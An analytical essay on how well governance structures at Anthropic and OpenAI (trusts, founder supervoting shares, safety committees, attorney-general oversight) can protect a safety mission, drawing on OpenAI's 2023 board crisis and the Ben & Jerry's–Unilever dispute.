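Under the version of Anthropic's charter that loops examined, nobody could turn the Class T share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. loops concluded that any way to dismantle the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published. By the time of the listing, dissolving the trust reportedly required the agreement of all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders. In thezvi's summary, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

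These accounts are consistent only if the employees' votes count separately. If the shareholder majority meant a majority of general votes, the founders' 61% would be enough without the employees. More plausibly, the founders must be unanimous and Class E shareholders must also agree, since Popular AI describes Class E as voting on specified protections. The accounts don't establish what fraction of the Class E votes is needed, so an assessor should leave that entry open.

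The fraction matters less if employees would side with the founders anyway, since their separate vote would then not protect the trust. thezvi reports that employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, which favours those with less to gain personally from a high share price, but they might still be loyal to the founders. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026).

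The unanimity requirement may be the better protection. Four founders can direct the Class F share, but one founder who sides with the trustees could block the trust's dissolution.

The founders' share has no expiry date, but a sunset rule ends it if enough of them leave. If fewer than three founders remain at Anthropic for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company redeems the Class F and Class E shares without payment, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Five of the seven founders would have to leave, and the change would then take at least 540 days. Until the fifth departure, the remaining founders would keep the full 50.1%, and if only three were left, any two of them could direct it.

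KSL reports that once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of directors with overlapping three-year terms. Companies have often used such staggered boards to resist takeovers, because a buyer can't replace all the directors at one meeting, but they could also slow down a guardian. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove the directors of a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct. The trust would need an exception in the charter to keep its power to remove a director over a disagreement.

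Anthropic also planned for the possibility that the trust loses its Class T share. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose, even if the new holder had no commitment to the mission. The mission would then depend on directors chosen by someone other than the trust.

### OpenAI's rules after October 2025

OpenAI needed two state attorneys general to accept its restructuring. Kathleen Jennings of Delaware published her conditions in a statement of no objection, and Rob Bonta of California signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. The OpenAI Foundation kept its power over the directors of OpenAI Group.

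The terms go further on safety than ordinary public benefit corporation law does. When the Group's directors decide a question of safety or security, they may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds for release. In the same situation, Anthropic's trustees would have to act through directors.

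The committee's information rights are also fairly strong. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the Group's. He may attend the Group's board meetings as an observer, and he receives the information its directors regularly get, so he should hear about a planned release before it happens if management tells the directors.

The answers about appointment and removal are less reassuring. At the time of the restructuring, Altman and every other Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the Group's board. The agreed terms required only that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, not sit on the Group's board. A board can normally change the membership of its own committees. Unless another rule prevents it, directors who voted for a release on the Group's board could then use their seats on the Foundation's board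 to replace the committee that blocked it.

The attorneys general are the outside check on such a move. OpenAI must give them advance notice of significant changes to its governance, and both can go to court to protect a charity's purpose. Anthropic's trust has no comparable public supervisor. But a right to notice is weaker than a veto, and both attorneys general are politicians with limited staff and many other duties. If nobody intervenes, OpenAI releases the model, because the committee can stop a release but its approval isn't required.

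### Who can enforce a public benefit corporation's duties

Hardly anyone can enforce the balancing duty that Delaware law places on the directors of both companies. Directors do not owe a duty to members of the public merely because those people have an interest in the company's public benefit. A person harmed by an AI model may be able to sue over the injury, but not over the directors' failure to weigh her interests properly.

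Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.

Listing therefore made Anthropic's duty much easier to enforce. At the company's May valuation, the 2% stake needed to sue was worth about $19 billion. At the end of its first day on the Nasdaq, 2% was worth $35 billion, but plaintiffs together needed only $2 million in shares, about 0.0001% of the company. A hundred employees or small investors with $20,000 each could meet that requirement. At OpenAI, which is still private, only the Foundation and a few very large investors are likely to meet the 2% threshold.

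Anthropic's trust probably couldn't bring such a case based on its own stock, because its single Class T share is neither 2% of the company nor worth $2 million. Although the trust was created to protect the mission, it would have to rely on its power over directors or on another stockholder suing.

Plaintiffs with enough shares to sue would still face a standard that is very forgiving to directors. Directors meet the balancing duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. If Anthropic's board read a long safety report, debated it and released a model that half the experts considered too dangerous, a court would almost certainly let the decision stand. Plaintiffs can use the duty against directors who ignore the mission entirely or have a personal conflict of interest, but it does little to protect the mission when directors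 consider it and choose profit.

The legal form does protect directors who choose the mission. Investors who complain that a delay cost them money have to meet the same standard, which is forgiving to directors. This protection is valuable to guardians who are willing to act, but it can't make reluctant guardians willing.

In Delaware, a company can also stop being a public benefit corporation if its board proposes the change and its stockholders approve it. Approval once took a two-thirds vote, but since 2020 a majority of the outstanding voting stock has been enough unless the charter requires more. Under that default rule, Anthropic's founders could provide the needed stockholder votes by themselves, but directors loyal to the trust could block the proposal if they held a majority of the board.

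### How removal rules limit a safeguard

A safeguard that the parties to a conflict can remove is only as strong as the rule for removing it. Let *p* be the chance that people with the power to overrule or abolish a guardian would do so in a major conflict. Even if the guardian is certain to act, the chance that its protection holds can't exceed 1 − *p*. If *p* were 0.4, a figure invented for illustration, that chance would be at most 0.6. Better trustees can't raise this limit unless their reputation makes others less willing to overrule them.

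The value of *p* depends on who opposes Anthropic's trust. The trust looks well protected against public investors, who can't outvote the founders. It also looks fairly safe if the founders disagree with each other, because dissolving it takes all seven. It is most exposed when the founders are united and the employees agree with them. That could easily happen in a race with a competitor, since the people building a model may sincerely believe the world is safer if they finish first.

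The 2026 rules therefore changed which conflicts the trust is likely to survive. In 2023, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could have overridden the trustees, and angry investors might have assembled one. If the founders' approval is now required, investors can no longer do this alone, so the trust is safer from outside investors but depends more on the seven founders.

### The rules may change before the conflict comes

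A judgment of Anthropic's documents can quickly become outdated. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared the seven versions of the prospectus that Anthropic had submitted to the securities regulator. The first version left control with the trust and did not include the founders' Class F share, which Anthropic added in a later draft. On 7 October, loops described a charter without that share and correctly expected the company to amend it again just before the listing. An assessor who had relied on the first draft or that charter would have reported that the founders had no guaranteed majority.

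Some future changes are easier to anticipate because the rules already provide for them. The founders' departures would start the sunset, the board would become staggered, and the trust's relative power would grow. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety, so its greater power might not bring greater caution. An assessor can list each scheduled change with its trigger and judge the resulting design separately.

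Unscheduled changes are harder to foresee, and the amendment rule is the best guide to them. It shows who would have to agree, whether the guardians would be told in advance and how long the process would take. Stockholders of a Delaware company normally get at least ten days' notice of a meeting, but a board can often meet the same day. Guardians who need three weeks to replace a director will probably lose to opponents who can change the rule in an afternoon.

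### The designers' case for an amendment route

Morley and colleagues chose not to make the guardians' powers permanent because they wanted room to repair mistakes in a new design, and they made amendment easiest at the start, when they knew least. The supermajority required to amend the rules would rise as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful, so the rules would be hardest to change when the trust mattered most.

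They also wanted protection against the trustees. Trustees who choose their own successors may become careless, fall out with each other or pursue a private cause, and no election would remove them. Jesse Fried, a law professor who studied guardians at an earlier company, complained to Fortune that they "couldn't easily be removed" however much damage they did. Investors are also less likely to put up billions of dollars if a handful of trustees can harm the business and nobody can stop them.

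This is a convincing case for having some way to amend the trust, but not for giving control of it to the people the trust may have to restrain. A company could require a court or an independent panel to find that the trustees had abandoned their purpose. It could also publish every proposed amendment six months before it takes effect, which would give employees, regulators and customers time to respond. The delay would do little harm if the amendment only repaired a drafting mistake, and would matter most if founders wanted to remove the trust during a dispute over a release.

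## Predicting whether guardians will use their power

Founders would have reason to remove a trust only if its trustees had objected to something. Charters and prospectuses can't show whether trustees will object, so an assessor has to predict it from the pressures on the trustees and how other guardians have behaved. The closest case is OpenAI in November 2023, when its guardians used their strongest power and had to reverse the decision within five days.

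### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board had a very strong legal position. The nonprofit controlled the business outright, and its directors chose their own successors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, conclude that the directors appear to have been obliged only to pursue the mission and apparently owned little or no equity in the business. OpenAI had also told every investor that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

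The board had six members, two of whom, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, ran the company. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the research organisation RAND; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. At noon on 17 November, these four told Altman in a video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. Brockman resigned in protest. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fried and Reiter believe that the directors acted at least partly because they thought Altman was releasing products too quickly and telling them too little, though personal conflicts may have contributed.

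Microsoft owned 49% of the business and had committed up to $13 billion to it, but it learned of the dismissal only moments beforehand. It publicly stood by OpenAI and Murati but privately pressed for Altman's return, as did the investment firm Thrive Capital and other investors. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One of them answered that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". On 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told employees that it stood by its decision. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join it to lead a new AI research team.

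The next day, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. On 22 November the board gave in. Altman came back as chief executive, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, two new directors joined him, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to meetings. Altman regained his own board seat the following March.

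No court had ruled against the directors and no stockholder had outvoted them, and they could lawfully have refused to resign. But if 700 people had left, the board would have kept full control of a company with about 70 employees.

Witnesses added to this account in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Sutskever testified that he had considered acting against Altman for at least a year before the vote and that, at the board's request, he had gathered evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*. In an earlier deposition, he had said the resulting document was 52 pages long. He also said that he avoided the internet for most of the weekend after the vote and did not know at first that Microsoft had proposed to take in OpenAI's staff. During those days, the remaining directors met Anthropic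 to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. This testimony suggests that the directors had prepared their case against Altman far more thoroughly than they had prepared for the reaction to the vote.

Murati testified that Altman had been "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her and others (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She also said he had once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviewed models before release (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, 2026, citing The Verge). When Altman texted her during the crisis to ask how things were going, she answered "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026). Yet she signed the letter demanding his return, so we can't assume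 that all 700 signers had confidence in him. Many employees may simply have wanted the company to survive.

This evidence is limited. Sutskever and Murati both left OpenAI to start competing companies, which gives them some reason to think badly of Altman. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that when Altman was questioned about his honesty, he mostly asked the lawyers to point him to specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of the accusations. The jury's verdict didn't settle who was right.

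### A model of the guardian's decision

Let *h* be the chance that a guardian's action holds, *v* its value to the mission if it does, and *k* the cost of acting. The cost includes losing a seat or a friend, and also the harm that a failed attempt could do to the mission. A guardian acts if

*h* × *v* > *k*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that stopping a dangerous release gains 100 points for the mission and that any attempt to stop it loses 20. The guardian should then act if the chance of success is above 0.2. Success requires that enough employees stay, investors keep funding the company, and suppliers keep providing computing power. If these conditions are independent and each has a 0.9 chance of being met, the chance of success is about 0.73. The expected gain is about 73 points, which exceeds the 20-point loss, so the guardian acts. If the chances are instead 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, the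 chance of success is only 0.18. The expected gain falls to 18 points and the guardian does nothing, even though each condition is at least as likely to be met as not.

In practice, these conditions aren't independent. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest outside investor, a supplier of its computing power and the alternative employer for its staff, so one decision by Microsoft affected all three. If the conditions tend to hold or fail together, the chance that all of them hold is higher than the product of their separate chances. It could be as high as 0.5, the chance of the least likely condition, in which case the guardian would act after all. An assessor should therefore identify the people or companies that could make several conditions fail at once.

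Employees' equity makes them less likely to stay. OpenAI was worth more than $80 billion in November 2023, and TIME notes that the staff who campaigned for Altman held valuable shares. Dismissing him put that money at risk. Microsoft offered them jobs, and every signature made it riskier to be among the few who stayed. The stakes have grown since. Sutskever testified that his holding in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion in May 2026. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and several competitors would hire many of them. Being able to sell shares on the stock market could make employees more relaxed about a costly delay, since part of their wealth would no longer depend on the company, but it could also make it easier for them to quit.

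Investors have the most influence over a company that will soon need more of their money. Anthropic's guardians are in a better position than OpenAI's were. According to thezvi, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, before it listed, and held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Unhappy stockholders can sell their shares and push the price down, but they can't take that money back. However, the cash is only about 16% of Anthropic's commitments for computing, which thezvi puts at roughly $800 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* points out that Anthropic must pay for much of the computing capacity whether it uses it or not. A long halt would cut the company's income without cutting these bills.

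Dependence on outside computing power matters more if guardians believe the mission requires the most powerful models. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that a witness at the trial agreed that OpenAI needed large amounts of computing power to develop commercial products, but said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". A guardian who agrees with her can risk a break with a supplier. Anthropic has reduced this risk by using several suppliers, so none of them has as much power over it as Microsoft had over OpenAI in 2023. Its commitments include $120.5 billion to SpaceX.AI, $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. But all four also develop AI, and any of them could offer jobs to Anthropic's staff during a crisis.

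The model also helps predict which powers guardians will use. Suppose that dismissing a chief executive is worth 100 points to the guardians and has a 0.2 chance of holding, but they would lose 30 points by trying. The expected value is 20, less than the 30 they would lose, so they leave him in place. A two-month delay might be worth only 20 points, but if it has a 0.8 chance of holding and they would lose only 5 points by asking, its expected value is 16 and they ask for it. Guardians with a long record of modest interventions may therefore still avoid the most important one. By this measure, OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release more easily than Anthropic's trustees, who might first have to replace directors.

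Guardians decide whether to act based on their estimate of *h*, which may be wrong. OpenAI's directors probably overestimated it. Trustees who underestimate it will give up on conflicts they could have won, and outsiders will never hear about those conflicts. Reliability is therefore the chance that the guardians act multiplied by the chance that their action holds if they do. If both are 0.5, reliability is 0.25.

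The failed dismissal at OpenAI in November 2023 may have changed both chances. Every trustee of an AI company now knows how a dismissal can end, which probably makes dismissals rarer. But a board could also learn from what went wrong by finding a successor who won't join a revolt within three days, preparing an explanation that employees will accept, and speaking to the main suppliers before the announcement. We don't know whether better preparation would have made the dismissal last, since most of the staff might have threatened to leave anyway.

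### Whether guardians will do too little

Legal scholars who study these companies mostly expect guardians to give way to pressure for profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, concludes that a gradual drift from social purpose towards profit may be "inevitable", as Fried and Reiter summarise it. The note describes employees paid in shares as "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than about the mission. Roberto Tallarita argued in the Harvard Business Review in 2023 that the profit motive would be hard to restrain, even with creative governance structures, at a company that needed as much cash as OpenAI did. Gad Weiss, whom Fried and Reiter also cite, adds that venture capitalists pay in stages and can ask for less emphasis on safety before each payment. A founder whom the company can't easily replace has similar leverage.

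Fried and Reiter also point out that a company can reward managers for profit because it can measure profit, but nobody can write a bonus scheme for benefiting humanity. A trustee who blocks a release may lose friends and her reputation, while the benefit is spread across everyone else. She will act only if she cares enough about the mission to accept a personal loss.

A board can drift from its mission without anyone betraying it, as directors who object leave one by one and more agreeable people replace them. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, writes that Altman selected OpenAI's current board. This is slightly overstated, because D'Angelo helped dismiss Altman in 2023 and still sits on the Foundation's board. But the three other directors who voted for the dismissal have left, and their successors know that.

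The simplest form of this prediction is that guardians never dare to act. The events of 2023 are evidence against it, because four directors acted with the whole company at stake. Fried and Reiter use the case to argue that guardians may do too much. The case fits better with a prediction that guardians will act rarely, lose when they do, and then be replaced by more cautious people. This version is hard to test from outside, because an unused veto may mean either that guardians saw no need to act or that they didn't dare.

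Fried expects something milder at Anthropic. He told Gioino in June that its trustees could push the company in a certain direction but "can't go too far", and would back off if investors really disliked their plans. He was describing a trust that a supermajority of investors could end. Ending it now reportedly requires all seven founders, so by the same reasoning the trustees would defer more to the founders than to the investors.

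TIME reports that after the OpenAI crisis, worried investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't. Dario Amodei later said that the company's checks and balances made such an event much harder. This was a sensible answer to customers who feared that a supplier might collapse. But the crisis began when guardians dismissed a chief executive they didn't trust, and a structure that prevents such crises may also prevent such dismissals. In the spring of 2024, Anthropic's trust had elected only one of the company's five directors, so it could not have removed Amodei.

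### Toner and McCauley's case for outside oversight

Toner and McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman, argued in The Economist in May 2024 that self-regulation without outside oversight "will end up unenforceable, especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives". They praised some companies' genuine efforts to develop AI responsibly, but wanted governments to play an active role.

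If the main problem is that trustees lack courage, as amoral drift implies, a company can look for braver ones. But Toner and McCauley were willing to act and still lost. On their account, better trustees would help only a little, because the employees, investors and business partners who can defeat a guardian all gain from the company's profits.

Government rules could help because they would be harder to escape. OpenAI's employees could credibly threaten to leave because Microsoft was ready to hire them and had no equivalent board to restrain their work. If a law had applied the same safety requirements to both companies, employees could not have avoided them by moving. Common rules would also make a guardian's success more valuable to society. Fried and Reiter expect companies without guardians to rush into any profitable business that a company with guardians gives up, so a single company's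 restraint may do society little good. In the model, competition reduces *v* as well as *h*.

Toner and McCauley know more about the failure than almost anyone, but they have an interest in blaming the incentives rather than their own preparation. One failure can't show that every internal safeguard would fail. The Pentagon dispute showed that a company's leaders will sometimes accept a large loss voluntarily, but not that guardians could have forced them to.

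OpenAI's restructuring is better evidence for their argument. The company had been ready to give up the nonprofit's control, but the two attorneys general, who held no shares and whom no one at OpenAI could dismiss, helped preserve it. This supports outside oversight, but it also shows that internal governance can help a regulator. Without the nonprofit, the attorneys general would have had much less to defend and a weaker legal basis for intervening.

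### Whether committed founders are better than rules

Anthropic takes a different view in its prospectus. It describes its seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as The Straits Times reported from a copy of the filing, and gives them a majority of the general vote to protect them from market pressure. If the people running the company want to protect the mission, trustees don't need to replace directors or win over a hostile management, so a decision to put safety first is much more likely to hold.

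Some evidence supports Anthropic's founders. They have stayed together for more than five years and have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it lost revenue by holding to its limits on weapons and surveillance. The founders also have a reason from OpenAI's history to trust people more than documents. TIME reports that Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's charter when he worked there, but he and Anthropic's other founders did not think it was enough to keep them there.

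The founders also need the special share's extra votes because investors could otherwise easily outvote them and insist on a more profitable policy. Amodei owns only about 2% of Anthropic, one of the smallest stakes of any founder and chief executive to take a company public in recent decades, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. His small stake also means he would lose less money by protecting the mission. If doing so reduced Anthropic's value by $100 billion, he would lose about $2 billion and other shareholders would lose the rest. But for the same reason, founders with control but little ownership can pursue a mistaken idea mostly at investors' expense.

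The 80% pledge reduces the founders' financial incentives without removing them. A founder with $20 billion would still keep $4 billion. He might also want a high share price so that he can give more to the causes he plans to support, and he could find that reason to avoid a costly delay harder to resist than a selfish one.

The argument from character is really about how often the company will need its governance. Let *g* be the chance that the leaders themselves choose the mission in a major conflict. If they don't, the governance protects the mission with probability *r*, its reliability, so the mission loses with a chance of (1 − *g*)(1 − *r*). With invented numbers:

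| Leaders choose the mission (*g*) | Governance reliability (*r*) | Chance that the mission loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.12 |

Much better governance reduces the risk by only 6 percentage points when leaders are committed to the mission, but by 36 points when they are not. So governance matters most when leaders stop wanting the mission, and a company whose leaders stay loyal to it may go for decades without finding out whether its governance works. Good decisions by Anthropic's founders are a reason to raise *g*, but they provide very little evidence about *r*.

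Founder control may also increase *g* but reduce *r*, because the votes that protect founders from investors would also protect them from the trust if they were disloyal. The Los Angeles Times found it unclear what would happen if the trustees came to believe that the founders had lost their devotion to safety and tried to correct the company's course. It also compares Anthropic's stated purpose with Google's "Don't be evil" and notes that US regulators accused Google of deceptive privacy practices seven years after its listing. Those cases ended in settlements and a $22.5 million penalty, which is much too small for us to infer how founders behave when most of their company's value is at stake.

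OpenAI's founders once worried about this problem. Altman testified that they had asked Musk what would happen to the company if he controlled it and then died, and that Musk said he might leave it to his children. Musk had also promised to reduce his control over time, but Altman didn't believe him because he had rarely seen startup leaders give up power over a successful company (Gold and Delouya). Altman was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit when he said this, but his observation applies just as well to Altman himself and to Anthropic's founders.

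Anthropic's founders seemed to share the worry in 2023, when Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described them as handing control of their board to outside experts who would "help keep them ethical". The trust still elects most of the board, but the founders have since taken a voting majority, and that arrangement relies much more on seven people not changing.

### Choosing and keeping leaders as part of the design

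A defender of founder control can reply that a company influences how good its leaders are. It decides whom to hire, promote and reward, and its trustees elect directors who can choose the next chief executive. If those choices reliably produce leaders who want to pursue the mission, the company's governance is partly responsible for *g*.

This reply is largely right, because guardians can do the most with the least resistance when they make appointments. Refusing to appoint a candidate when a chief executive retires is far easier than dismissing a chief executive whom 90% of the staff support, because few employees will threaten to resign over somebody who hasn't yet become their boss. Trustees who would lose a fight over a release might still prevent that fight by choosing the right directors several years earlier.

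Selection is hard to do well, though. According to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026), Anthropic reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate wrote anonymously that he had admitted he would not be happy. Many others can guess which answer the interviewer prefers, and some applicants reportedly spend more than $4,000 on private coaching. The question may put off a few people who care only about money, but pledging most of one's shares to charity is better evidence than an interview answer because it means giving up money.

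People also change after a company has chosen them. An engineer who joined a small laboratory in 2021 may feel differently about a delay now that her shares are worth millions. And if the founders control hiring and promotion, their successors will probably share their blind spots. Fried told Gioino that anyone designing a governance structure should imagine successors "who are not as congenial" as the present leaders. Trustees with their own views about who should run the company could offer some protection, as long as they don't simply approve the founders' choices.

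Even perfect selection for loyalty would leave a serious danger, because leaders devoted to the mission may conclude that the best way to serve it is to win. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's central plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. People who believe their lab is the safest have a strong reason to keep it ahead, even if that means taking risks they would once have refused. Hiring more devoted people could make this worse. The company would need a guardian who shares the mission but doesn't assume that the company's success is essential to it.

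Outsiders can observe part of this selection before a major conflict, because prominent people often leave publicly. Jan Leike, one of OpenAI's safety leaders, quit in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic later that month. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. A single departure may reflect an ordinary disagreement or a better offer. But if the people most likely to object keep leaving and the company replaces them with people who rarely object, its guardians will have fewer allies in a conflict.

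## What happened when comparable guardians were tested

OpenAI's directors lost most of their staff's support within three days, but one company's experience is a poor basis for predicting another's. Guardians have also fought owners at ice cream, newspaper and chocolate companies. An assessor can count how often the guardians won, but she must first decide which cases to include.

### Choosing the cases before counting them

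A past case is useful if it resembles the new one in ways that affect the outcome. The guardian should be of the same kind, because a trustee who can block a decision is in a different position from an adviser who can only complain. The conflict should also set the mission against the owners' money or control, because a trustee who wins a dispute about where to hold the annual meeting may still be unable to stop a profitable product.

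The assessor should write down what counts as success before she looks at the results, because people who know how a case ended can easily find a reason to include it or leave it out. In the counts below, a guardian's power *held* if the guardian had got its way by the time the dispute ended, and *failed* if its opponents had. If the opponents got their way only after months of waiting, the outcome is a *delay*. Each conflict is counted separately, since the same guardian can win one and lose another.

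Fried and Reiter use a much narrower class. Its companies have outside investors, guardians who appoint their own successors and can override those investors, and a mission that everybody understood from the start to be sharply at odds with profit. They find that only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic qualify. Mission-minded bodies also control Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, but these companies have no outside investors to override. The definition fits the AI companies closely, but it leaves only two companies whose guardians have been through an open fight.

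### Ben & Jerry's from 2000 to 2022

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded their ice cream company in Vermont in 1978 and used it to promote social causes as well as make money. By 1999 its shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak, which attracted buyers. The consumer goods group Unilever bought it the following year for $326 million. To secure the deal, Unilever accepted an arrangement that Fried and Reiter believe no company had tried before.

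Unilever appointed two of the subsidiary's eleven directors. The other nine were independent directors who elected their own successors, and only a majority of the independents could remove one of them. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way that a majority reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever chose the chief executive, for whom all the employees worked, and kept control of finance, operations and everything else.

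For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private, though the independent directors sometimes considered suing. The directors appear to have won at least one dispute, over the chief executive's 2008 proposal to close a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. They later told a court that they had objected because the closure would devastate the local economy, and that Unilever then agreed to keep the plant open.

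Ben & Jerry's and Unilever broke publicly over Israel. Avi Zinger had made Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, and sold it both there and in the territories Israel has controlled since 1967. Campaigners began pressing the board to end sales in those territories around 2014. Anuradha Mittal, who also ran the nonprofit Oakland Institute, became the board's chair in 2018. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

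The directors didn't even control the announcement. The chief executive added a promise that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the board told NBC that the statement did not reflect its position. Fried and Reiter explain that Israeli law forbids a company to refuse sales based on location, so the company probably could not leave the territories without leaving Israel too.

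At least six US states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued, and so did some of Unilever's investors. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of its stock market value in a very short period, and Gioino gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Neither figure isolates the cost of the dispute, because Unilever also published disappointing results in the same week as the announcement and failed in a bid for a large consumer health business the next January. The pension funds sold almost $1 billion of securities in a company worth about $150 billion. The directors' decision clearly hurt Unilever, but probably by much less than the reported losses.

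Unilever settled with Zinger in June 2022 by giving him the business, including the rights to the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand and everything else he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories for as long as he liked. The independent directors sued on 5 July, arguing that Unilever had given away part of a brand they were supposed to safeguard. A judge refused to block the transfer. In a settlement that December, Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million for human rights groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent. It also agreed to buy ingredients from a Palestinian almond collective, and the two sides later set the amount at $2 million a year for at least ten years.

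### The lawsuits and the spin-off

The settlement led to new disputes. Unilever rejected the groups that Mittal chose in 2023, and an arbitrator found the rejection reasonable. Unilever also rejected her next choices. In November 2024 the independent directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had withheld money, blocked four statements about Israel and threatened to dismantle the board. Unilever denied the allegations.

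The conflict then spread to Ben & Jerry's staff and charity. Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that the directors accused Unilever of ousting a chief executive because he supported the company's activism, while Unilever said he had resigned voluntarily. In June 2025 Unilever cut off funding to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, whose trustees it accused of resisting an audit. Greenfield resigned that September, saying the independence Unilever had guaranteed in 2000 was gone.

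By then Unilever was moving Ben & Jerry's and its other ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which listed its shares in December 2025. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independents resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026), six of the eight directors had left by late January, and the two who stayed had links to the owners.

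A federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed most of the directors' lawsuit on 21 August 2026. He found that the board's powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*, 2026). The former directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and seek the missed payments on their own behalf, so the court has yet to decide whether Magnum was entitled to remove them.

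This ruling shows why it matters who can sue if somebody breaks a rule. The independent directors had broad powers and were almost impossible to remove, but they couldn't enforce the company's legal rights against its owner. A lawyer reading the agreement in 2000 might have noticed this, but outsiders had little reason to look for it during the twenty years in which the two sides avoided a public fight.

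Ben & Jerry's has independent directors again. *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reported that three people with experience in fields such as civil rights and environmental justice joined the board in August. According to Fried and Reiter, however, Magnum had planned to appoint a new chair, who would then appoint the other independent directors. If Magnum kept to that plan, it indirectly chose the directors who may have to oppose it.

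### Whether the directors defeated their own aim

Fried and Reiter call the outcome "double trouble", meaning that the guardians harmed investors and also achieved the opposite of what they took their mission to be. The directors wanted to end sales, but Zinger, a licensee who had needed the company's consent to renew, became an owner who needed no one's consent. They argue more broadly that guardians answer to no one and have no financial reason to choose their disputes well, so they may do too much as easily as too little.

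Fried discloses in the paper that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes it covers. He doesn't identify the dispute or the side that hired him. His involvement is a reason to be more careful with the paper's judgments, such as its description of the directors' conduct as a "civil war" that they started. It doesn't cast doubt on the dates and contract terms, which come mostly from court filings and press reports.

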